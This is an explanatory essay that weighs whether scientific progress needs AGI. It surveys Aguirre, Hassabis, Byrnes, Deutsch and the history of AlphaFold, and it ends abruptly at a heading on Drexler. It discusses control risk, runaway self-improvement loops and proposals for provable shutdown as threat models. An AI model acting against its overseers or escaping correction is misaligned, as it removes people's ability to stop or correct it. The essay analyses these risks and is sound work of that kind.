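# Is artificial general intelligence needed for scientific progress, or are skilled researchers with narrow AI enough?

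## What the question asks and what its terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that could do the full range of human cognitive work about as well as a capable person, without direction. Several of the largest AI companies aim to build one, and supporters often justify this aim by what AGI would do for science, such as curing diseases, creating new technologies and solving old problems. Others question what a general system would add to the specialised AI that scientists already use. The answer matters outside science too, because many people on both sides think that AGI carries a control risk, the chance that the system acts against its overseers' intentions and nobody can correct or stop it. If science doesn't need AGI, one of the better reasons for taking that risk becomes weaker.

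A short exchange on LessWrong, a web forum where AI risk has long been discussed, contains most of the disagreement. It appears in the comments on *Too soon*, an essay whose writer mourns a mother's death and weighs the lives that faster AI progress might save against the danger that it kills everyone. One commenter argued that medicine needs specialised tools like AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, not a general agent that can also write books and reserve flights. Another, a self-described "aging researcher", called AGI "a necessity" and said that without it, the chance of anyone now alive reaching 200 was roughly zero. Someone asked what AGI could do that specialised tools and one or more skilled researchers could not.

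A bystander guessed that without general AI we would not know the right questions to ask or which specialised AIs to create. The questioner replied that if AGI means a system "generally as intelligent as a human, but not significantly more intelligent", then by definition it would not be much better than a human at finding the right questions. The bystander basically agreed, but added that AGI would still bring broader capabilities and more risk.

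That reply was probably too hasty. It depends on one of several definitions of AGI, and the two people who argued that AGI is necessary made different claims about what it is necessary for.

### What "necessary" could mean

Science has progressed without AGI, so the strongest version of the claim, that it cannot progress at all without AGI, is false. Nobody in the exchange believed that version. Karl von Wendt, who argues for the specialised route in *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, remarks that today's world would look magical to someone from the 17th century, and that we got here with technologies that each served a fairly narrow purpose. This history doesn't settle the question, though, because the people doing the work had general intelligence. Both sides can agree that research needs general intelligence somewhere, but they disagree about whether people can keep providing it.

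A weaker claim is that some discoveries are out of reach without AGI. The bystander's guess is most naturally read this way, since more time and better tools will not answer a question that no one thinks to ask. Evidence for this claim is hard to collect. If people with specialised tools have failed to solve a problem for thirty years, that shows little, because they may still solve it. Protein structure prediction looked like that sort of problem until a narrow system made most of the progress. Stronger evidence would be general systems, working without human direction, repeatedly making discoveries that capable people with good tools had missed despite searching hard in the same fields, and making them by asking questions no person had asked. One case would show little, since people also make discoveries by luck. If a team with narrow tools makes a discovery that supposedly needed AGI,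 the claim is false for that discovery but could still hold for others.

Von Wendt accepts that a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive work, could very likely do things that no network of specialised systems could. This concession doesn't apply to a human-level system.

The ageing researcher's claim was about speed. To help "anyone currently alive", the treatments have to arrive before today's infants die of old age, so within about a century. Another commenter under *Too soon* expected everyone alive today to be dead by 2150 if AI research stops. Someone who thought the same treatments would arrive in 2400 without AGI could accept both statements.

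The useful evidence for a claim about speed is how long comparable projects take with and without a general system, and which step holds up the rest. Speeding up any step other than this bottleneck barely helps. The time researchers spend choosing questions, however, is a poor guide to the value of better choices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers spend six months of a ten-year project deciding what to study. An AGI that made the same decision instantly would save only 5% of the time. But if nine in ten such projects lead nowhere because researchers chose the wrong thing to study, perfect choices would multiply useful output by ten, even if every project took as long as before.

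"Necessary" also implies that nothing else would do the job. One participant in the thread mentioned enhancing human intelligence as another way to speed up research on ageing, and put its chance of success above 1%. More researchers or more money might provide some of the same speed. Anyone arguing that AGI is necessary, rather than just useful, has to rule out these alternatives. Whether the extra speed justifies the control risk is a separate question, and the ageing researcher told readers to do their own expected-value calculation (the value of each outcome, weighted by its probability).

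### What counts as AGI

The "by definition" reply works only for the definition the commenter picked, and there are many others. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre asks governments to prevent AGI from being built. He describes AGI as a combination of autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and the ability to adapt) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre thinks this combination makes people so effective, and that AI with all three properties would let a company replace them wholesale.

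Aguirre dislikes "human-level" as a standard. People differ enormously in their ability at any given kind of work, so there is no single human level, and an AI can be far better than people at arithmetic or recall but worse at something else. He defines "full" AGI as a system that can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and can also acquire new skills and apply them in new fields. He notes that no human meets this standard, though a large collection of top experts might if one could combine them. He calls systems that do a broad range of tasks at the level of a typical professional "human-competitive", and those that do so at the level of an expert "expert-competitive".

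If AGI in the LessWrong exchange means Aguirre's full AGI, the reply fails, because a system with the joint ability of many experts could well find better questions than any one of them. Von Wendt uses the term for a system that improves itself until it becomes a superintelligence. So two people can argue against AGI in nearly the same words while one means a tireless colleague and the other means a machine that surpasses all of us. The LessWrong commenter admitted that the line between AGI and superintelligence is hard to draw.

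Commercial definitions of AGI have even less to do with scientific progress. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Aguirre reports that, according to leaked documents, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft sets the threshold at $100 billion of revenue. A system could meet either definition by doing a huge amount of office work without producing a hypothesis worth testing.

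Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the field should drop AGI as its guiding goal because the shared word creates an illusion of consensus. They think researchers would do better to pursue several specific goals and state the purpose of each. They decline to define AGI themselves, and they find "generality" ambiguous too. They list eight notions of it in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system performs, the variety of data it takes in, and its performance on cases it never met in training. The choice of notion matters, since AlphaFold is quite general when judged on proteins absent from its training data but not general at all when judged on the variety of tasks it performs.

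The modest definition in the opening sentence seems the most useful one for a question about science. It is close to what the LessWrong commenter meant, keeps superintelligence separate, and includes autonomy, which the phrase "as intelligent as a human" leaves out. However, arguments for AGI that rest on an unstated assumption of something much smarter than a person will look weaker under this definition than intended, and should be considered separately as arguments for superintelligence.

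### Narrow AI, general-purpose models and agents

Narrow AI does one kind of task and cannot work outside it. Aguirre compares it to ordinary software because people can predict what kind of task it will do, even when its results surprise them. A chess program may find a move that no grandmaster expected, but it will only play chess. Aguirre also claims that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task that a person can do, engineers could probably devise a way to score performance and train a narrow system to beat people at it. This claim is limited to well-defined tasks, and it is far from obvious how one would score the quality of a research question.

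A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, including ones its developers never trained it for. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, are the main example. Some people call them narrow because they learn only to predict words. Aguirre thinks this is misleading, because predicting text well takes so many different abilities that the training produces a general system.

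An agent pursues a goal through many steps that it chooses itself, acting on the world as it goes. Developers commonly build one by giving a general-purpose model tools, such as web search and the ability to run programs, and adding software that feeds the model's outputs back in as new inputs. Aguirre gives the example of a mathematics problem, where one copy of the model might propose several solutions, another might check each of them, and a third might write up the answer.

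Aguirre's three properties put some distance between these systems:

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Very low; a person submits a protein sequence and decides what to do with the result | Very low; molecular structures only | Far above any person at its one task |
| Chat model | Low; it waits for a request | High | Uneven; expert at some tasks and unreliable at others |
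| Autonomous research agent | High over its steps, usually low over its goal | Depends on the model and tools inside it | Mostly that of the model, plus whatever tools and checking add |
| AGI | High, goals included | The full range of human cognitive work | About that of a capable person |

As the agent's row shows, "autonomy" can mean choosing the steps or choosing the goal. An agent may work for days without help, choosing its own steps, on a question that a person gave it at the start. That is a lot of independence for most purposes, but the bystander's guess was about who knows what to ask, and in that respect such an agent is no more advanced than a chat model.

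The original question offers a choice between AGI and specialised tools used by skilled people, which leaves out general-purpose models under human direction. Such a model is too broad to be narrow AI, but it isn't AGI either, so long as people set the goals and it falls short of a capable person at some of the work. The term "tool AI" doesn't resolve this, because people use it in two ways. The commenter under *Too soon* meant specialised systems like AlphaFold. Aguirre means a combination of narrow AI and general-purpose AI with guaranteed control. The wider sense is better, so "tool AI" here means AI designed to stay under human direction, with limits on its autonomy, generality or capability.

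A general-purpose model directed by a scientist is best treated as a third case, separate from narrow AI and AGI. If the scientist uses it to get a result that no narrow system could have produced, that result counts against the view that narrow AI is enough for everything. It does not show that science needs AGI, because a person directed the work. It therefore matters how much direction the person gave, and at which point in the work. The model's name alone is not enough to classify a result, because the same model can be used as a chat assistant or as the core of an agent.

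### The stages of research

"Doing science" is too broad a term for answering this question because it covers several kinds of work. Suppose a laboratory studies a bacterium that has become resistant to an antibiotic. The researchers first choose a question. They could look for a new drug, study how the resistance spreads between hospitals, or find out why the old drug stopped working, and they choose the last. They then hypothesize that a mutation has changed the shape of the protein the drug attaches to. To test this, they plan to put only that mutation into bacteria the drug still kills and keep an unaltered batch for comparison. They then run the experiment by making the change, growing both batches at various doses of the drug, and counting the survivors.

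Suppose the altered bacteria survive twice the usual dose, while the resistant strain from the hospital survives twenty times the usual dose. Interpretation is working out what that result means. Here, the mutation probably explains part of the resistance, and something else explains most of it. Finally, the group has to judge whether the finding is worth publishing, whether it is a reason to look for the missing factor, or whether it suggests that searching for a new drug was the better project all along, and this judgement is also how the group chooses its next question.

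Question choice here means deciding which problem, hypothesis or tool is worth the effort. It covers the start and end of the example and part of the hypothesis stage. Execution is the calculation, coding, experiment, analysis and writing that follow. AlphaFold would help this laboratory at one stage, by predicting the protein's shape. A chat model could make suggestions at every stage if asked, and an agent with the right equipment might carry out the work from design to interpretation. As von Wendt describes narrow AI, people usually give the system a specific problem and then apply its output, so the first and last steps are still done by people.

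The bystander's guess concerned those two ends, and its second half was about knowing which specialised AIs to create. That is also a choice of question, but about instruments instead of bacteria. For example, before AlphaFold could predict anything, people had to decide that protein shapes were worth building a specialised system for.

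## The case that science needs AGI

Written out in full, the bystander's guess about questions and specialised AIs becomes an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Question choice is the scarcest part of science. Laboratories have more skill, equipment and computing power than good questions to use them on.
2. Choosing good questions takes knowledge and judgement from many fields.
3. A narrow system can't do it.
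4. People can do it, but too slowly, or with too partial a view of what is already known.
5. Therefore, large gains in science need an artificial general mind.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 are empirical. One could check whether choosing questions is the scarcest part of research by comparing what laboratories gain from better questions with what they gain from faster work. Tracing the origins of the questions behind important discoveries would show how often they drew on several fields. But nobody can test the claim that people are too slow until someone sets a deadline, as the ageing researcher did.

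Premise 3 is mostly a matter of definition, because a system limited to one kind of task can't do work that draws on many fields. But it supports the case for AGI only if premise 2 is also true, and many scientific questions can be answered mostly from within one field. A chemist deciding which of 500 similar compounds to test next needs to know a lot about those compounds and hardly anything about other fields. A system built to rank compounds could make that choice.

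Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow without two more empirical claims, neither of which the bystander's guess includes. The first is that an AGI would choose questions better or faster than people do, which the questioner on LessWrong denied. The second is that general-purpose models under human direction can't fill the gap.

### Hassabis on asking the right question

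Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on AlphaFold, supports part of this argument. Hassabis and Manyika (2026), in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, an interview in the Winter/Spring issue of the journal *Daedalus*, discuss what AI systems still lack. Hassabis calls asking the right question "the hardest part of science". A system that solves a difficult problem is useful, he says, but coming up with something like the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1859, is much more difficult. He adds that nobody fully understands how human experts do this and that AI systems certainly can't do it yet. This is one of his reasons for thinking that they weren't close to AGI at the time of the interview. (Another is that they were inconsistent, and could solve olympiad problems but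 fail at elementary mathematics when someone phrased a question differently.)

However, "hardest" doesn't mean "scarcest". When Manyika asks for the most important unsolved problems, Hassabis names the nature of time and gravity, and how they fit with quantum physics. He says that some of these questions have seen little progress in more than fifty years. Protein structure prediction was also a fifty-year-old problem when AlphaFold came along. In all these cases, people knew the question but not the answer. A supporter of premise 1 could reply that "What is gravity?" is too broad to work on, and that specific, testable hypotheses are scarce. That seems reasonable, but it makes the premise harder to check, because finding the right hypothesis is often most of the work of solving the problem.

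Hassabis also addresses premise 2. He admires polymaths like Aristotle and Leonardo da Vinci because they saw no boundaries between subjects, and he expects the biggest advances of the next ten to twenty years to come from combining distant fields. He has a good record, but he doesn't support this forecast with a count of past discoveries. He also expects AI, used as a tool, to help by finding what different fields have in common, so he apparently doesn't think that combining fields has to wait for AGI.

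For the next decade or so, Hassabis expects human experts to supply the conjectures and hypotheses, with AI tools making those experts perhaps ten or a hundred times more efficient. He thinks this will be enough for a new golden era of discovery. After that, he says, it is hard to be certain, but the systems may become more like collaborators. He agrees that choosing the question is the hardest part and that AI can't yet do it, but he still expects very large gains without AGI. Although his company is trying to build AGI, his position for the next ten years is close to that of people who think skilled researchers with good tools are enough.

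His forecast does give a good reason to expect choosing questions to become more of a bottleneck. In the invented ten-year project, researchers spend six months deciding what to study and 114 months on execution. If tools made the execution a hundred times faster, it would take a little over one month, and the whole project would take about seven. Deciding what to study would then take up 84% of the time, up from 5%.

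On the other hand, a bad question now wastes one month of execution instead of nine and a half years. Researchers can try several questions and keep whichever produce useful results, so they need less judgement about each one. This should work for simulations, but it won't help much with a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. The argument for AGI is therefore more convincing in fields where thinking has become the slow step and a wrong guess still wastes a lot of time.

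### The regress argument

The second half of the bystander's guess, about knowing which specialised AIs to create, leads to a regress. Hassabis's account of how DeepMind picks problems shows how the regress starts. He looks for problems that can be described as a search through an enormous space of combinations, with a clear objective to maximise or minimise. He also needs enough data to learn the shape of that space or a simulator that can generate more, and ideally both. Among the problems that pass, he prefers "root node" problems, whose solutions open up whole new branches of research.

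Protein folding suited narrow AI, but people had to make that judgement. An average protein could fold in roughly 10^300 ways, so checking them one by one would take longer than the age of the universe. Structural biologists had worked out about 150,000 structures over thirty or forty years, which was just about enough for an AI to learn from. They could also compare any prediction with a measured structure, and better predictions would help people design drugs.

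Narrow AI systems can't determine for themselves which problems are worth solving, however many of them there are. By Hassabis's criteria, a narrow system built to decide which others are worth building would need a space of possible problems to search, data about which problems turned out to be worthwhile, and a measure of worth. Someone would have to choose that measure, and citations, patents and lives saved would each produce a different list. Data about past successes might also be a poor guide to a problem unlike any before it. A third system could choose the measure for the second, but someone would then have to choose the third system's measure.

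This seems right, but any general intelligence can end the regress, including human intelligence. Whether the argument shows a need for AGI depends on how many of these decisions science requires. One decision to work on protein folding led to a system that predicted the structures of all 200 million proteins known to science over about a year. People can easily make a few dozen decisions of that kind, if that would give most biologists enough to work on, but they probably can't keep up if every laboratory needs a new specialised system every week.

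Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that with AGI, nobody, human or AI, would have to develop a separate system for each field. In *Foom & Doom 1* he points out that there are 8 billion copies of basically one human brain design, and that a copy that wants to do industrial design can "just figure it out". He expects copies of a single AGI design to do the same. One reader replied that this isn't importantly different from AIs learning whatever skills they need. If the reader is right, a general-purpose model that writes specialised programs on request might save much of the same work. A person would still have to make the requests, but that takes much less time than building each system by hand.

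### Byrnes on invention and agency

Byrnes also argues more directly that tools will be too weak, because they can't come up with new ideas and inventions the way an agent can. By a tool he means a system that isn't trying to do anything in particular, which is a narrower sense of the word than "AI designed to stay under human direction".

According to Byrnes, inventing is mostly deciding which lines of thought to follow and when to abandon them, so a system that invents has to be an agent. Suppose an engineer wants a battery that works at −60°C (an invented example). She thinks of a new electrolyte but finds that it freezes. She decides that everything in that chemical family would freeze too, and drops the family. Then she goes back to an idea she gave up on last year for a reason that no longer applies. Most of her lines of thought fail, and she makes progress only because she keeps deciding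 which one to follow and when to abandon it. She makes these decisions because she wants the battery. A system that only answers the question in front of it makes none of them, however good its answers are.

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will be more intelligent than tools as well as better at acting, so people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, describes agency as central to how AI systems can become more intelligent, because a system that acts can learn from the results. Its examples are strategic games, piloting vehicles and writing programs. These are real successes, but in all of them the system finds out fairly quickly whether it did well. A scientist who picks a research question may not find out for ten years, so the examples are weaker evidence that agency helps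 with choosing questions than that it helps with carrying out the research.

Not everyone accepts that agency is necessary. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that they hope could be the foundation for safe superintelligence. Byrnes himself used to be more favourable to tools. His *In defense of oracle ("tool") AI research* (2019) proposed focusing on systems that only answer questions, because these would be safer than agents and easier to coordinate on.

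Byrnes's argument is problematic as evidence that science needs AGI, because when he calls tools too weak, he mostly means too weak to help before some other group builds a dangerous agentic AGI. A tool could fail that test and still be extremely useful to science. Byrnes expects even a system that knew only about mathematics to produce lots of interesting proofs.

An agent also doesn't have to be an AGI. A research agent could decide which electrolyte to try next even if someone else had asked for the battery. So if Byrnes is right about invention, it requires agency, which could come from a person or a limited agent. The engineer could make the decisions herself and use a tool that answers her questions, though the work would go only as fast as she can decide. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says he doesn't expect large language models to scale to superintelligence and expects a different kind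 of system, "brain-like AGI", to reach it. His prediction is about something much stronger than the research agents people build from language models, so the success or failure of those agents is only indirect evidence about it.

### Deutsch on explanatory knowledge

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded quantum computation, has a deeper reason for thinking that narrow AI can't choose questions. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that all new knowledge comes from conjecture and criticism. A thinker guesses at an explanation, looks for what is wrong with it, and guesses again. Deutsch argues that data alone can't produce explanatory knowledge, by which he means understanding and not just the ability to predict. Bayesian updating, the standard method of revising the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in, can choose between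 guesses or adjust them, but someone has to make the guesses first.

Deutsch uses chess programs to explain what AI does. A chess position has far too many possible continuations to search, and he says that every improvement since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the program's attention more tightly to moves likely to lead to a win. Unlike a person, the program can't consider switching halfway through a game to playing the most interesting move instead of the best one, or inventing a new game. Deutsch thinks this limitation is what makes it good at chess.

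Deutsch thinks science doesn't work like this, because nobody can fix the objective in advance. Objectives are ideas too, and the thinker creates and keeps changing them during the search. Hassabis's third criterion for a suitable problem was a clear objective. If Deutsch is right, any system that needs a clear objective from the start depends on someone else for the most creative part of the work, and premise 3 is more than a matter of definition.

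In *David Deutsch*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel pressed Deutsch with the example of a program that studies financial history and makes a trillion dollars on the stock market. Deutsch answered that the value would lie in the human idea of how to find trades that others had missed, just as the value of the first paperclip lay in the idea rather than the bent wire. Patel objected that systems like AlphaZero start as almost blank networks and work out good moves by themselves, so the program should get credit for the trades. Deutsch accepted that this was possible in chess but not in the economy, where most value comes from new knowledge. His example was the idea that a smartphone would be good to have, at a time when most people thought it wouldn't work. He said that an AGI could have had this idea but that no AI could.

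Deutsch's view leaves little room for anything between AI and AGI. *Knowledge Creation and Its Risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of one of his talks, lists the claim that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. Someone could hold this view whatever AI systems did by crediting a person with every result, but Deutsch has said what would change his mind. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he responds to a test proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. If a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it, Deutsch would consider this convincing evidence of general intelligence.

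The argument so far supports the case for AGI, but Deutsch also thinks that people can understand anything an AGI could. He argues that the brain is a universal computer, and that any universal computer can emulate any other. On this view, human brains can think anything an AGI can, limited only by speed and memory, which technology can equalise. He used the same universality in a 2012 essay, hosted by the Oxford Martin School, to argue that AGI must be possible. If he is right, science needs general intelligence, but that intelligence doesn't have to be artificial.

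Deutsch is less convincing about speed. Patel doubted that anyone could expand the memory and speed of human brains so easily, and until someone does, the difference matters a great deal. If an explanation would take a person 10,000 years to find, people can find it in Deutsch's sense, but this is no use to anyone alive. Deutsch blames academic culture for the slowness of science and thinks that, without it, physicists could have invented quantum computers in the 1930s and built them in the 1960s. If so, a better culture would give us some of the speed that others hope to get from AGI, but it is very hard to check what physicists would have done.

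Another complication in using Deutsch's view to argue for building AGI is that his AGI would be a person who chooses its own goals, and it could refuse to play chess or study ageing. According to the Leverhulme Centre's summary, he regards trying to shackle such a mind's thinking as slavery. On this view, people could try to persuade an AGI to work on cancer, but it would be wrong to build one that couldn't choose to do anything else.

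### Where the extra speed would come from

The stronger claims mostly turn into claims about speed, so it matters how AGI would speed up science. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm from AGI, and their background assumptions include three relevant mechanisms. The AGI they have in mind matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. That is well above "a capable person", so some of what they expect may not apply to a less capable system.

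AI could advance science by automating abilities that people already have and running them at much larger scale and speed. Shah and colleagues think that this alone could lead to results beyond anything humans accomplish. How close the AI must be to AGI depends on which abilities it automates. Narrow systems and general-purpose models can run calculations or write code at great scale while people choose the questions. Running many copies of a system that does all of a researcher's work, including choosing the questions, would need something close to AGI.

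AI systems could also work directly with representations of things that people don't understand intuitively. Shah and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which they say has an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any human's. But AlphaFold is a very narrow system, so this ability doesn't require AGI.

The third mechanism is a feedback loop. AI systems automate research and development, which produces more AI systems and more efficient ones, and these automate even more research. For the loop to keep accelerating, AI has to take over nearly every step, including deciding which ideas about AI are worth trying, because any steps left to people would limit its speed. The loop doesn't strictly need AGI, since a system could be an excellent AI researcher and know nothing about cell biology. But it needs a system that sets its own research agenda in at least one field, and a successful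 loop would probably produce AGI before long.

Of the three, the feedback loop offers the largest gains and has the least evidence behind it. Shah and colleagues call it plausible based on research on economic growth models, but nobody had observed a runaway loop when they wrote. They bring it up because it would leave people very little time to notice problems and react to them, rather than as an argument for building AGI.

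## The case that skilled researchers with narrow AI are enough

People who think that science can manage without AGI point out that millions of researchers already have general intelligence. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers already supply general intelligence.
2. Narrow AI supplies the search and prediction that people are bad at.
3. Together, researchers and narrow AI cover every stage of research.
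4. An AGI about as capable as a person would only duplicate what the researchers do.
5. It would also bring a control risk.
6. Therefore, science doesn't need AGI and is better off without it.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. Premise 4 works only if AGI means something no smarter than a person. Premise 5 is a reason not to build AGI, but it doesn't affect whether researchers with narrow AI are enough, since they could be enough even if AGI were safe.

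Premise 3 is trivially true in one sense, because people covered every stage of research long before computers existed, but that doesn't show that narrow AI adds anything. The argument is interesting only if the narrow system speeds up whichever stage holds the project back and people keep up with the rest.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, replying to *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, compared narrow AI to the body's specialised cells. Stem cells can turn into any kind of cell, but they are also especially likely to become cancerous. By the commenter's count, an adult has about 200,000 stem cells in reserve and more than 30 trillion specialised cells. The analogy is good, but the body still needs its stem cells. In the argument above, researchers fill that role, and it is an open question whether there are enough of them.

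### Who did what in AlphaFold

The LessWrong commenter who preferred specialised tools gave AlphaFold as the example, and it is still the best one. Biologists posed the problem it was built to solve. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and Christian Anfinsen found that an unfolded protein returns to the same shape when allowed to refold. The sequence of amino acids must therefore more or less determine the shape, so it should be possible to predict the shape from the sequence. Anfinsen won a Nobel Prize in 1972, and according to the Nobel Committee for Chemistry's *Computational Protein Design and Protein Structure Prediction* (2024), his finding began the long search for a way to do this.

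Experimenters supplied the protein structures that AlphaFold learned from. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) point out in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that measuring one structure took months or years of painstaking work. The results went into a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which held only a few hundred structures until the 1990s but about 150,000 by the time DeepMind needed them.

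In 1994 John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP, a contest held every two years that measures how well methods predict protein structures. Experimenters who have just solved a structure keep it secret while contestants predict it from the sequence, so nobody can adjust a method to fit the answer. The score is roughly the percentage of the chain that the prediction puts close to the right place, and a prediction that scores about 90 is as good as an experimental structure. Through 2016, the best average score on the hardest proteins stayed below 40.

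Researchers outside DeepMind also found one of the most useful clues. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, even if they are far apart on the chain. *Starting at Go*, an account of how machine learning came to solve the problem, calls this idea foundational. Researchers can therefore guess which parts touch by comparing versions of a protein from many species. CASP added a category for such guesses in 1996, but they remained unreliable for twenty years. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also appear to change together, and the early methods couldn't distinguish such pairs from pairs that really touch. Better statistics mostly fixed this by 2016.

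DeepMind then built the predictor. Its first version borrowed a design from image recognition and scored about 60 in 2018. The team replaced this design with one that keeps an entry for every pair of amino acids and revises the entries repeatedly. The designers arranged these revisions around triangles of amino acids, because the distance from A to C can never be more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. In 2020 the new version scored about 90. Jumper and colleagues report a median error along the protein's backbone of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped to assess that round, describe many of the predictions as essentially indistinguishable from experimental structures in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021).

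DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute then published predictions for about 200 million proteins. AlphaFold also estimates how reliable each part of a prediction is, so biologists know which parts to trust.

AlphaFold did only one step of this work, but it was the slow step, and AlphaFold cut it from months or years per protein to seconds. Premises 2 and 3 hold about as well here as anyone could hope.

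The process took fifty years. An AGI might have shortened it a bit, since a better statistician could perhaps have corrected the contact predictions before 2016. But for the first twenty years there were only a few hundred structures to learn from, and an AGI no smarter than a person would have had to wait for experimenters to determine more.

The work also isn't finished. *Exploring the Power of Machine Learning in Analysing Protein–Protein Sequences* notes that static predictions don't fully capture how proteins move or how they change chemically after a cell has built them. The published predictions also need updating. In *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database*, Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues (2025) found that 631 of the 20,504 full-length human entries, about 3%, conflicted with the sequence records of June 2025, because DeepMind had used sequences from April 2021. Rerunning AlphaFold on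 those proteins is easy, but someone had to notice the conflicts first.

### Problems that suit a narrow system and problems that don't

AlphaFold may be an unusually favourable case. One way to check how far its success generalises is to see which other problems meet Hassabis's three conditions for a suitable problem: a vast space of possibilities, enough data or a simulator, and a clear objective. He thinks many do, and in Hassabis and Manyika he names fusion, weather, material design and fundamental mathematics.

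Protein design, the reverse of AlphaFold's problem, passes. The researcher chooses a shape and looks for a sequence that will fold into it. The number of possible sequences is vast. When Dahiyat and Mayo designed a protein of just 28 amino acids in 1997, they had about 10^27 sequences to search, according to the Nobel Committee for Chemistry. The Protein Data Bank supplies data, and formulas for the energy of a folded chain serve as a crude simulator. The objective is clear, since the sequence should have as low an energy as possible in the chosen shape. David Baker's group wrote a program called Rosetta to do this kind of search, and in 2003 used it to make a protein of 93 amino acids with a fold that nobody had found in nature. X-ray measurements matched the design. Rosetta didn't learn from examples the way AlphaFold did, but it too works only on proteins.

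Designing what a protein does is harder than designing its shape. In 2008, Baker's group made new enzymes for reactions that no natural enzyme speeds up. The enzymes worked, but much more slowly than natural ones, and researchers had to improve them through laboratory evolution. This is probably because a design's energy is a good measure of whether it will fold into the intended shape, but a poor measure of whether it will speed up the reaction.

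Hassabis uses general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a test for AGI. The test is whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1910 could come up with the theory, which Einstein published in 1915. He says current systems clearly could not. A narrow system would have an even worse problem, because nobody in 1910 could have told it what to search for.

Suppose that someone in 1910 had built a system to find the law of gravity that best fits the motions of the planets. The best-known fault in Newton's theory was that Mercury's orbit turned about 43 arcseconds per century faster than the theory predicted. To account for this, the astronomer Asaph Hall had suggested in 1894 that gravity weakens with distance to the power of 2.00000016 instead of 2. The Moon's motion turned out to count against this, but a system built to adjust Newton's formula would have tried another adjustment.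 Einstein started with the conflict between Newton's gravity and his own special relativity, and with the fact that a falling person doesn't feel their own weight. His theory describes gravity as the curvature of space and time instead of as a force, so no search through force laws would have found it.

So the problem had no defined space to search and hardly any data that Newton's theory didn't already explain, and the obvious objective was misleading. Yet it was as good an example as there is of what Hassabis calls a root node problem. A problem's importance is therefore a very poor guide to whether a narrow system can help with it.

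This is where the case for researchers with narrow AI is weakest. People can do such work without AI, as Einstein did. But if narrow AI doesn't help with the hard part, a researcher who uses it is no faster than one working alone. The most important discoveries may mostly be like this, in which case narrow AI would speed up the rest of science but not these. That still wouldn't show that an AGI would do better.

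The best reply is that people can make an unsuitable problem suitable for narrow AI. Protein structure prediction would have failed the second condition in 1985, but it passed thirty years later because experimenters had filled the Protein Data Bank. Hassabis wants to do something similar for the living cell. AlphaFold 3 predicts how biological molecules interact in pairs, and he hopes to model a whole chain of reactions next, then a simple cell such as yeast. Biologists could then explore in simulation and use the laboratory mostly to confirm what they find. This may well work for cells, but it wouldn't have worked for gravity in 1910, because more data on planets would have given the system more to fit without giving it a new kind of theory to try.

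### Aguirre's Tool AI

*Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, proposes that governments block AGI and superintelligence but let people build nearly everything else, as long as it stays a tool. Aguirre worries least about systems with only one of three properties: autonomy, generality and high capability. Examples are a bot that bids in auctions (autonomous), a small language model (general) and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program (highly capable). Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and would need careful management.

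"To do better nuclear physics, we don't need AI to be a nuclear physicist," he writes, because we already have nuclear physicists. He makes the same point about biologists and chemists, who he says want powerful tools and would make enormous gains with them. For work that takes several kinds of skill, he suggests combining AI components with ordinary software so that people can follow what each part is doing. The whole system would be general and capable, even though no single part would be close to AGI.

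Aguirre wants people to make the important decisions. Whenever a system acts by itself, he also wants its builders to be able to state the probability that it exceeds its limits and justify that number. Ideally, they would prove mathematically that, for example, a person can always shut the system down. Programmers can write such proofs today for quite short programs and simple properties, and he calls the larger aim very ambitious. So some of the tools he wants science to rely on don't exist yet.

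He acknowledges that curing every disease would take longer without AGI, and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that waiting keeps the option open. If AGI turns out to offer something that tools can't, people can build it once they know how to do so safely, and almost everyone will still benefit.

The ageing researcher on LessWrong would probably object to "almost everyone". About 60 million people die each year, so more than two billion would die during a forty-year delay, although no treatment would have prevented all of those deaths. Many people alive now could die waiting, even if future generations would lose little. Aguirre can reply that an uncontrolled AGI could kill them too, so whether waiting is better for them depends on how likely that is.

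Aguirre uses "tool" broadly enough to include general-purpose models. If a discovery required a language model working under a scientist's direction, that would be evidence against premise 2 but not against his view.

### Drexler's AI services

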